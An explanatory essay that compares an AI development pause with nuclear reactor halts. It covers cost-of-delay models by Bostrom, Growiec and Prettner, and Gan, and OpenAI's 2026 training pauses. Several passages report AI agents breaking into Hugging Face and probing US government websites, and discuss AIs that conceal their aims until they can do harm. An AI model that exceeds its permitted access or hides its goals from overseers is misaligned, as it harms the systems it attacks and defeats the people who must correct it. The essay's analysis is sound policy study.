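The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) reports that many energy analysts trace the slowdown in US reactor licensing to the concentration of authority in the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The article concludes that governments should regulate each use of AI separately, rather than create a single AI regulator or impose a moratorium on AI development. It compares this to electricity, where building codes cover wiring and product safety rules cover toasters. But the Atomic Energy Commission already held its central authority in 1974, its last year, when US regulators issued a record 23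 construction permits, so centralisation alone can't explain the slowdown. The article also dismisses the fear of a hostile superintelligence, a main reason people give for wanting a pause, as closer to science fiction than science.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at nuclear power for nearly the opposite purpose, to learn whether societies can turn down a technology that would bring them large gains. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes from case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger that they can. Many countries limited nuclear power, sometimes losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Korzekwa thinks one reason is that regulators take the blame for an accident but get little credit for a plant that runs well.

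*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a later article on the AI Impacts blog, argues that a long halt to AI progress could be as undramatic as the long gap in new US nuclear plants. In its thought experiment, someone told in 1978 that no US nuclear plant begun after that year would open until 2023 might expect a nuclear war or an economic collapse. In fact, growth probably slowed a little and other industries kept advancing.

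Hanson and AI Impacts could both be right about nuclear power, since a halt can kill thousands of people a year while the economy keeps growing. They disagree about how much AI would add if it went ahead, and the history of reactors provides no evidence about that.

Critics of the analogy object that AI is unlikely to decline as nuclear power did. Changing safety rules helped make reactors expensive, and the industry then lost the skills to build them cheaply. For AI to decline the same way, regulators would have to interrupt training so often that models became more expensive than the people whose work they do, and engineers would have to leave the field. That is hard to imagine for existing models, because copying software costs almost nothing. It is more plausible if a halt lasts decades, because AI Impacts expects that money and talent would move to other industries in that time.

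### Staking everything on one bet

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in March 2023 in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power, writing that building reactors at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. But he objects to treating AI as the same kind of technology, because a faulty reactor fails in predictable and limited ways, while a faulty AI might appear to work well and wait until it could do the most damage.

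Alexander concedes that opponents of every technology argue that the one they oppose is a special case, so he adds an argument from gambling. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet once a day on a coin flip at double or nothing, and guesses right 75 percent of the time. If she bets everything each day, she will have about $7,600 on average after five flips, but one wrong guess ruins her, and the chance of that within five flips is 76 percent. The Kelly rule gives the share of her money to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run, which here is half. Her money then typically grows by about 14 percent per flip, and no single loss can ruin her.

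On this view, most technologies are small bets with good odds. Society recovered from leaded petrol and from thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects. But developing a technology that could destroy the world risks everything. If humanity tried ten such technologies, each with a 50 percent chance of disaster, its chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

This is a serious gap in the nuclear comparison, since even the worst plausible reactor accident would leave nearly all of the world intact. But the Kelly rule does not settle how large a risk justifies a halt. Read literally, it forbids staking everything on a bet with even a tiny chance of loss, which would have ruled out the first vaccination. Alexander accepts such tiny risks, so his conclusion depends on how large the risk is. If each attempt carries Aaronson's 2 percent risk instead of 50 percent, the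 chance of surviving ten attempts is 82 percent.

The risks of a world without advanced AI matter too. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argued that someone who puts the chance of a killer AI at one in a million, and the chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation this century at 10 percent, should not base the decision on the AI scenario. This argument favours building AI only if AI would make nuclear war less likely.

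### Two kinds of AI pause

An AI pause can mean switching off systems that people already use, which resembles Germany's nuclear phase-out, or halting the training of more capable ones, which resembles not building more reactors after the 1970s.

| | Closing a reactor | Halting the use of existing AI | Halting the training of more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | Past generation is on record | Companies have records of use | Nobody has seen it yet |
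| Replacement | Coal, gas, imports, lower demand | People, older models, foreign services | Today's models, rival developers |
| Harm from the replacement | Studies of smoke, heat and cold | Trials and accident records for some uses | No measurements |
| Comparison group | Other plants, regions or years | Countries or companies without the halt | None if the pause is worldwide |

The best nuclear evidence comes from closures of operating plants in Tennessee, California, Germany and Japan. Most proposals for an AI pause are about training new models, so the closest nuclear parallel is the estimate that 389 reactors were never built. That estimate is very uncertain, and converting it into deaths adds more uncertainty.

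Existing AI has measured benefits in some uses. In January 2026 *The Lancet* published a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening by Gommers and colleagues, which included about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists working without it. If a government banned the AI, each woman's scan would need a second radiologist again, and screening would miss about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. A researcher would still have to estimate how many of those women would die as a result. The trial also found 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance.

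The driverless car company Waymo has a similar figure for its own cars. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Banning the cars would therefore lead to about 100 injury crashes for every 18 it prevented, provided that passengers made the same trips with human drivers. But some would take a train or stay at home, much as Japanese households used less electricity after the shutdown. Waymo also has an interest in the result.

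A halt on training the most capable general models (frontier training) might not affect either system, since both already exist and do one job each. Counting their benefits as losses from such a pause would be like counting all the electricity from existing reactors as a loss from a ban on new ones. Software of this kind needs updating, though, and a pause worded to cover all large training runs could slow its improvement. Korzekwa notes that inspectors would find it hard to tell a data centre that trains an AI from one that updates a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction.

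### What would replace the lost AI?

Researchers can use grid records to identify the plants that replace a closed reactor, but the substitutes for AI are much harder to trace. If a government shut down every domestic chatbot service, a programmer who had relied on one could write the code herself, run an older model on her own computer, subscribe to a foreign service, or leave the program unwritten. Each choice would involve a different loss, and only the foreign subscription would be likely to leave a record researchers could find.

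Running costs largely determine which plant replaces a reactor, but people choose substitutes for AI by convenience, habit and trust as well as price. The harm from losing AI also varies far more by task than the harm from losing nuclear power. A megawatt-hour from a given coal plant does about the same damage however the electricity is used, but losing an AI that reads medical scans is much worse than losing one that writes birthday poems. An average harm per hour of lost AI use would therefore mean very little.

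If a halt applied only to training, people would keep the models they already had and lose the better ones they would otherwise have had next year or in ten years. In an early attempt to describe that loss, Aaronson wrote in his 2023 essay that a language model smart enough to be terrifying might also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Delaying such a proof would be a real loss, but the method used for reactors could not put a monetary value on it, because the delay would not cause any deaths.

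Medical discoveries would matter more for a death toll, but several steps in that estimate are unmeasured. A researcher would need to know which treatments a more capable AI would find, how much sooner it would find them than human scientists, and how long trials and approval would take. Economists have built formal models of delay that assume these numbers. For the corresponding steps, the nuclear studies used data from meters, pollution monitors and death records.

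AI also causes harm that a pause would prevent, and some of that harm is as hard to value as AI's benefits. A fair estimate of the cost of a pause would subtract the prevented harm, as Jarvis and colleagues subtracted the avoided accident risk and waste from the cost of the German closures.

### Work that moves abroad

Changes in foreign trade replaced about a fifth of the nuclear output that Germany lost, so some of the extra generation took place abroad. Economists call this leakage. Jarvis and colleagues could measure it because every power line across the border has a meter.

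AI work could move abroad far more easily than power generation. Cross-border power lines have limited capacity, but a user in a country that banned AI services could reach a foreign one over the internet within minutes. Nobody meters that traffic by task, so a study based on the country's own records might show a large fall in AI use when people had only switched to foreign suppliers.

Training is harder to move, because it needs very large numbers of specialised chips and skilled people. AI Impacts argues that when regulation crushes a centre of innovation, the work usually does not simply move to another country. It says that during the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but that these were less effective because the best medical research remained in the West. Nuclear power fits this pattern, since strict US rules seem to have slowed reactor research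 worldwide, and countries that build new plants still use designs developed before 1970.

The argument is weaker for AI because the work would not have to move. China already has strong developers, and they would continue if American companies stopped. President Trump relied on this point in September 2026, after meeting President Xi Jinping. He said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers can work remotely and that anyone can copy a finished system. It replies that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives regulators a small number of places to intervene.

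Leakage affects the benefit of a pause as well as its cost. If Germany closes a reactor and buys power from a French one, the risk of an accident in Germany still falls. If an American company stops building a dangerous AI and a foreign rival builds it instead, Americans may be in as much danger as before. A pause with high leakage could therefore have a low cost but almost no benefit.

A worldwide pause would solve that problem but make the costs of pausing harder to estimate, because no country would continue development and provide a comparison. The nuclear studies relied on places or times that the halt affected little or not at all, such as the Tennessee Valley counties that Severnini used for comparison. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that Hanson's evidence also depends on such comparisons, since other regions kept going when one blocked a change.

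Researchers could still check whether industries that used AI heavily fell behind those that used it little, much as He and Tanaka compared prefectures by how much nuclear power they had lost. This would work best for a halt on existing AI, though it would miss any loss that all industries shared. For systems that nobody had built, researchers could not know which industries would have used them most. They would have to extend past trends, the method that produced the least reliable of the nuclear estimates.

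### What OpenAI's pauses could reveal

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its own work. In July its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development and stop internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

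On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both events as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards during training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the accompanying halt covered only part of the company's training.

The second pause went further. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

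Neither pause took existing AI away from the public. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing the September suspension. Customers therefore lost little or nothing in those weeks, and the pauses offer no evidence about the cost of switching AI off.

Pauses by single companies might give some evidence about slower development. Other companies kept training when OpenAI paused, so a researcher could use the difference-in-differences method that Severnini applied to birth weights to compare OpenAI's later progress with theirs. This makes a pause by one company easier to study than a worldwide one.

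The comparison would still be poor. Davis and Hausman had thousands of hours of data from San Onofre's closure, at different levels of demand, while the September pause lasted eleven days and gives a single observation. Training a large model takes much longer than that, so staff could make up the lost time by rearranging other work or running the computers harder afterwards. Rivals were also affected, because they could win OpenAI's customers or tighten their own safeguards after reading about its problems.

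The cause of the pauses also makes them a bad natural experiment. Unlike the leak at San Onofre, the incidents at OpenAI affected what researchers would want to measure in ways other than through the pauses. They led to security reviews, which could have delayed OpenAI's models even without a formal halt. The company was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If the company's progress slowed that autumn, the shortage might be as good an explanation as the pause.

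Short pauses could be better evidence of what the extra time achieves. Hanson argues that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. OpenAI's experience partly supports him, since its staff discovered the problems by running the agents. But the company then changed how it works, and by November it was running frontier training without live internet access. It might have made that change without pausing. Still, the pause suggests that a halt right after an incident, with a specific fault to fix, can be useful even if people learn nothing new about AI during it.

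The pauses also test whether rivals will follow. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a coordinated safety pause with other leading developers, but that agreement might be difficult. If one company stopped for a few weeks and the others didn't, the results would show how quickly it loses customers and staff. Such losses are one reason an agreement is hard to reach.

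OpenAI's eleven-day pause was too short to show what a long halt would do, and its engineers were still there when it ended. Reactor builders lost skills over many years without orders, and Korzekwa argues that this kept reactors expensive and slowed safer designs. Korzekwa is also unsure how much limits on the use of AI would slow the development of dangerous systems, because a company could improve a model internally while releasing very little.

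### A technology without an accident record

The estimate of Germany's accident risk came from thousands of reactor-years of experience. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of a pause fear, so there is no comparable record for estimating that risk.

AI has a growing list of smaller incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Wheatley and colleagues used smaller reactor incidents to estimate the risk of a much larger disaster. Researchers could do the same for AI only if a catastrophe would be a bigger version of the incidents seen so far. Some catastrophes might be, such as an attack by AI agents that spread from one company to a whole banking system. An AI that deliberately concealed its aims would be a different kind of failure, and counting clumsy break-ins might do little to help estimate that risk.

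It is also unclear what to count as a unit of experience with AI. Korzekwa observes that someone who worries about nuclear waste will probably think two plants are about twice as bad as one, but a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. A year of running a reactor is useful evidence about that reactor's next year, but a year of running an AI model is weaker evidence about its successor, which may have new abilities.

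OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in September 2026, when it proposed that developers write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these safety cases a long-term aim, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

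People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe must therefore rely mostly on judgement. Aaronson puts it at about 2 percent, but warns that such estimates may rest on "made-up numbers". Alexander, who agrees with him about nuclear power, has put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. Estimates of the chance of a German reactor accident over 21 years varied even more, from 0.4 to 12 percent, but they came from counts of past accidents, and each further year of reactor operation can narrow them. Another safe year with AI would do less to settle the disagreement between Aaronson and Alexander, because the system Alexander fears would behave well until it could do serious harm.

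## How do researchers estimate the cost of delaying advanced AI?

Researchers have to estimate the cost of delaying advanced AI with mathematical models, because no country has ever halted its development. These models have almost no data behind them, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

The conclusions differ widely. In one model, launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) raises life expectancy even if it has a 96 percent chance of killing everyone. In another, a 1 percent chance is too high to justify launching it.

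### Longer lives against the risk of extinction

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only how superintelligence would affect people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence nearly everyone now living will be dead within a century. Superintelligence might kill everyone at once, but if it goes well, it might lead to medicine that stops people from ageing. Bostrom compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

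His simplest test compares expected years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, the average would be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 percent.

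The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI cured many diseases without stopping ageing and added only 20 years, the ceiling would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The test also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable, but few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom adjusts for this using a health economics estimate that doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. A 1,400-year life is then worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, and the ceiling falls only to 93 percent.

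### How long to wait

A society could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 1 in 40 people dies each year before the launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and r measures how fast the risk falls.

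Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 45 percent, then 40.5 percent. The best time to launch is then after about nine years, when the risk reaches 19 percent. If research cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, it would be best to launch immediately, because waiting would achieve so little. If it cut the risk by 90 percent a year, the best wait would be about 20 months, because most of the danger would soon be gone. Long waits are best only when the speed of safety research is between these extremes.

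Bostrom then changes how the model values future years. Applying his formulas to the same example gives these results:

| Version of the model | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Each year counts 3 percent less than the one before | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Same discount, and life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |

Discounting future years lengthens the optimal wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. Assuming that each extra year is worth less than the one before also lengthens it. Assuming that life would be better after the launch shortens it, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement.

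The model probably overstates the cost of a short wait. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months at the model's death rate and about 11 years at the actual rate.

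The best length of delay also differs from person to person. In the example that starts at 50 percent, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that the best launch date comes earlier if policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and the sick.

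### A short pause at the end

So far the model assumes that safety research progresses at a constant speed. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system ready to become superintelligent, because they could then study the real system and use it to help with the research. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at an ordinary pace, and very slow progress after that.

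Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, even speeding up development is worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner.

He also models a pause in which developers keep testing the system. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80 percent risk fails four times out of five, so several passes in a row are good evidence that the risk is lower. But the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. Such a pause has option value, the gain from keeping a choice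 open until more is known, but only if the people in charge would delay after a failure.

The case for a late pause depends on the burst of rapid progress, which is a guess. It also assumes that the system does no harm before launch, but an AI can do damage while its developers are still studying it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Bostrom accepts that the world may become more dangerous around this time, and he sees this as a reason to keep the pause short.

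He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move abroad, or into military programmes that are exempt from the halt. Developers could accumulate chips and better methods during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. A pause too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to support one later. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

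### Why one ceiling is 97 percent and another 0.28 percent

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who decides for all of humanity. The planner can do without transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and consumption will grow by 1.75 percent a year. Or the planner can let AI take over the main decisions in the economy. Consumption then grows by 30 percent a year, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies immediately.

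In the baseline case, the planner should accept AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) If extinction were certain but came later, the planner should accept AI only if humanity would last at least 196 years after the takeover.

The ceiling is so low because extra wealth loses its value very quickly in the baseline. The well-being of someone who consumes C times the subsistence level is

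2 × (1 − 1/√C),

which can never exceed 2. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, so they already have 99.5 percent of the maximum. Even limitless wealth could add only another half a percent, which cannot justify much risk of losing everything.

The 47,000 looks like annual US consumption per person in dollars, which would put subsistence at about one dollar a year. If people today instead consumed 100 times the subsistence level, the ceiling would be about 6 percent.

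The table shows how the ceiling changes under other assumptions. The first and third figures are from the paper, and the others use the same formula with different inputs.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Baseline of Growiec and Prettner | 0.28% |
| Baseline, with people today at 100 times subsistence | 6% |
| Baseline, but extra wealth loses value more slowly, with no upper limit on well-being | 45% |
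| Baseline, but only people now alive count, and AI extends their remaining lives from 40 to 1,400 years | 44% |
| The same, without discounting future years | 97% |

The changes in the last two rows turn one paper's conclusion into the other's. A little under half of the gap comes from longer lives, which the planner's model leaves out. In that model, one person's death is not a loss if humanity carries on, so a cure for ageing would add no value. But Bostrom counts every death of a living person as a loss that AI might prevent. The rest of the gap comes from discounting, because a 3 percent discount rate makes the centuries after a successful launch almost worthless.

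The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which AI speeds up growth but brings a constant risk of extinction each year it runs. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run the AI, and the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much larger total risk, as the formula in the table shows. If AI only halved the death rate of people now alive, the ceiling on that risk would be about 23 percent, with the same 3 percent discount rate and the same fast-diminishing value of wealth.

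Growiec and Prettner treat lower mortality as equivalent to a lower risk of extinction from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war, and argue that the risk from those causes is tiny compared with the risk from AI. But ordinary deaths are a much larger yearly loss than the risk of extinction from those causes, so the argument shows that longer lives are unimportant only if preserving humanity matters and the deaths of individuals do not.

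They also calculate what safety would be worth if AI could not be stopped. Even when they assume that extra wealth loses its value more slowly, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. By that measure, a delay that made AI much safer would be worth a very large economic cost.

### The value of a month

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how much a month of pause changes the risk of catastrophe, depending on when the pause comes and what researchers do during it. The paper uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that starts with an AI that fully automates programming and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. If nobody slows down, there is a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose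 control of AI during those months. Gan stresses that these numbers are judgments, not estimates.

A pause gives safety researchers time to make all later models less dangerous, but the current model keeps running, which is a danger too. The value of a month is therefore

(share of later danger that a month of research removes × danger still ahead) − danger from running the current model for a month.

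Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up month by month and corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a hazard of 1.386. At the start of the 18 months, a month with the usual amount of safety research is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A one-month pause at that point would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent.

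The value falls as development goes on and eventually turns negative, so that a pause raises the risk.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of safety progress compared with usual | Month when a pause starts to raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All research computing power goes to customers | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| Safety research gets its usual share | 1 | 15.9 |
| Safety research also gets the share used to build stronger models | 2.16 | 16.7 |

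Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the 18-month period. By then the current model is already very dangerous to run, and little future danger remains for new research to reduce. Gan assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continued, a late pause would be worth more.

The months in the table depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred it by treating strict safety rules as a 12-month pause and using the AI Futures Project's judgment that such rules would cut the risk to about 40 percent. The project's 75 percent estimate does not affect the months, because a lower overall risk would shrink the danger ahead and the danger of the current model in the same proportion.

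Gan's results favour an earlier pause than Bostrom's, mainly because Gan counts the danger of running the current model and assumes that safety research does not become more productive. If Gan instead assumes that it becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Waiting until then cuts the risk only slightly more, by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

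A pause could help even if safety researchers learned nothing, because developers would resume with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points for this reason alone. This assumes that each step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are more dangerous, the jump in progress that worries Bostrom could raise the risk instead.

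Gan measures the cost of delay as the value of the AI services that customers lose. In one plan, a developer does only safety research for 7.5 months and then resumes, keeping the monthly risk below a fixed limit. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of their AI services over five years, but about half of the value over the first two years. The calculation leaves out people who might die while waiting for better medicine.

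### Lives lost in a year of delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Delaying advanced AI by a year would lead to that many additional deaths only if AI would prevent every death. If it would prevent a tenth of them, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million additional deaths.

The result also depends on how soon the benefits would come. Suppose AI would start to prevent a fixed share of deaths ten years after its launch. A one-year delay would push the start back to the eleventh year, so the people who could have been saved in the tenth year would die. The number of these deaths is the same whether the benefits start after one year or ten, but with a longer wait, other research is more likely to find the same treatments first. If it does, the delay would cause no extra deaths. The table uses, for illustration, a 5 percent chance each year that other research finds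 the treatments first.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Benefits start 1 year after launch | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.6 million | 0.4 million | 0.2 million |
| 10 percent | 5.9 million | 3.7 million | 2.2 million |
| 50 percent | 29 million | 19 million | 11 million |

Medical benefits from AI would quite likely take a long time to arrive. Bostrom himself expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Many people already die of diseases that existing medicine can treat, and new treatments would not save them unless they could get them. He assumes much faster change once superintelligence is launched.

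These numbers can be compared with the risk of extinction using the same break-even calculation as for reactors. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. If AI would soon prevent 10 percent of deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by only about 0.08 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the figure would be about 0.4 percentage points.

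Suppose the chance of extinction is 2 percent, in line with Aaronson's estimate, and a year of safety research would cut it by a tenth, or 0.2 percentage points. A year's delay would then save lives overall only if AI would prevent less than about 26 percent of deaths. With Alexander's estimate of 20 percent, the same research would cut the risk by 2 points, which would justify the delay even if AI would prevent every death. If the research achieved nothing, the delay would only increase deaths.

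This comparison counts every death equally. If AI gave each person it saved only 10 more years, while extinction took 40 years from everyone, the required fall in risk would be a quarter as large.

### Do future people count?

All these comparisons of lives leave out people not yet born. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. In the new paper he leaves this view for later work.

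In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises that choice. He writes that Bostrom can use the paper to argue for speed and then, when challenged, claim only to have worked out what follows from one moral view. Haggstrom cares about future generations and thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his objection does not depend on the exact number, because a calculation that adds up years of life gives no weight to people's wish for humanity to continue.

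Readers discussing the paper online made similar objections, and Bostrom answered some of them. He said that he does not necessarily hold the view he analysed, but that it could be one part of a more complex morality. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. His critics replied that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction. This is a good reply, because even modest concern for the future changes the results a lot. One reader assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent, this lengthens the wait from about nine years to 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent.

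Another reader pointed out that the simplest test gives the same answer if superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Most people would find that horrifying. Bostrom replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance. But the same comparison applies to his more elaborate models, in which the best time to launch often comes while the risk is still well above 10 percent.

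Several readers thought Bostrom neglected other ways to extend life, such as medical research without superintelligence. The paper does consider a sharp fall in death rates before the launch and finds that it lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically in most cases. It doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far.

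Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Such agreement would make the decision more legitimate, but voters may still misjudge the risks of building superintelligence or of delaying it. Most Germans, for example, supported the nuclear phase-out although its largest estimated cost, deaths from coal smoke, had received little attention in the public debate.

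## What can be undone after a halt, and after going ahead?

In the models of AI delay, a planner chooses how long a pause lasts. Real halts can last longer than planned, and society does not recover some of what it loses during them. Going ahead can also cause permanent damage.

### How three months became permanent in Germany

On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Merkel said that Germany "cannot go on as if nothing had happened". According to Global Issues' *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (2011), she announced new safety checks for all 17 reactors and a three-month moratorium on the extension of reactor lifetimes. The extension had been law only since December 2010, according to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety.

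During the moratorium, a government spokesman said there was no decision on whether the eight idle reactors would close for good, the energy news site Energia.gr reported. The government meant to use the three months to decide whether to keep the extension. The moratorium therefore set a deadline for a political choice, and a good result in the safety checks did not guarantee a restart. The safety commission found all 17 reactors basically sound, but a separate ethics commission recommended ending nuclear power within a decade because an accident could get out of control and safer alternatives existed.

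Parliament passed the phase-out by a large majority on 30 June, about two weeks after the three-month moratorium ended. The operating licences of the eight reactors expired when the law took effect on 6 August, according to the environment ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*.

Two things made it unusually easy for Germany to return to its nuclear phase-out after the Fukushima accident. The 2010 extension had left the rest of the older phase-out law in place, including its ban on new plants, so parliament only had to remove an exception that was a few months old. Merkel's party also unexpectedly lost a state election to the Greens soon after the accident, as The Conversation notes. Japan had no phase-out law to fall back on, and its government now wants its reactors to run.

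### What a closed reactor loses with time

A nuclear phase-out becomes harder to reverse once workers start dismantling the plants, even though a parliament can repeal the law in weeks. All of Germany's reactors are now at some stage of decommissioning. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz that the most recently closed reactors could still run again if the dismantling stopped, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, which concludes that up to 14 reactors could be restarted and that this will remain possible for several years.

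The signatories, who spent their careers in the industry, concede that the plants' owners have no interest in restarting them under current rules. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site News.de, accepts that a lot is technically possible but argues that a restart would bring more costs than benefits.

Skills and suppliers also disappear, though more slowly than the letter's critics might expect. Its signatories point out that plants of German or similar design are running or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina, so the industry still knows how to fuel such plants and train their staff. Germany's ability to restart therefore depends partly on what other countries do with their reactors.

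Restarting reactors cannot undo the premature deaths that the closures caused, about 7,800 by the end of 2017 at the rate of 1,142 a year that Jarvis and colleagues estimated. A restart in the 2030s would also prevent fewer deaths per terawatt-hour than keeping the reactors open would have in 2011, because German coal plants now run much less.

By late 2026 German politicians were arguing about nuclear power again. Merz has said he regrets the phase-out, while Peter Altmaier, a former minister who shaped Merkel's energy policy, defended it in April as a settled social contract, according to the news site Brussels Signal. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported that in November the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a stronger role for nuclear power.

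### Restarts in Japan and second thoughts in Spain

Japan had 54 reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The current figures come from the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*.

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors in March 2011 | 17 | 54 |
| Restarted after the halt and still operable, 2026 | 0 | 15 |
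| Idle but operable, 2026 | 0 | 18 |
| Closed for good | 17 | 21 |

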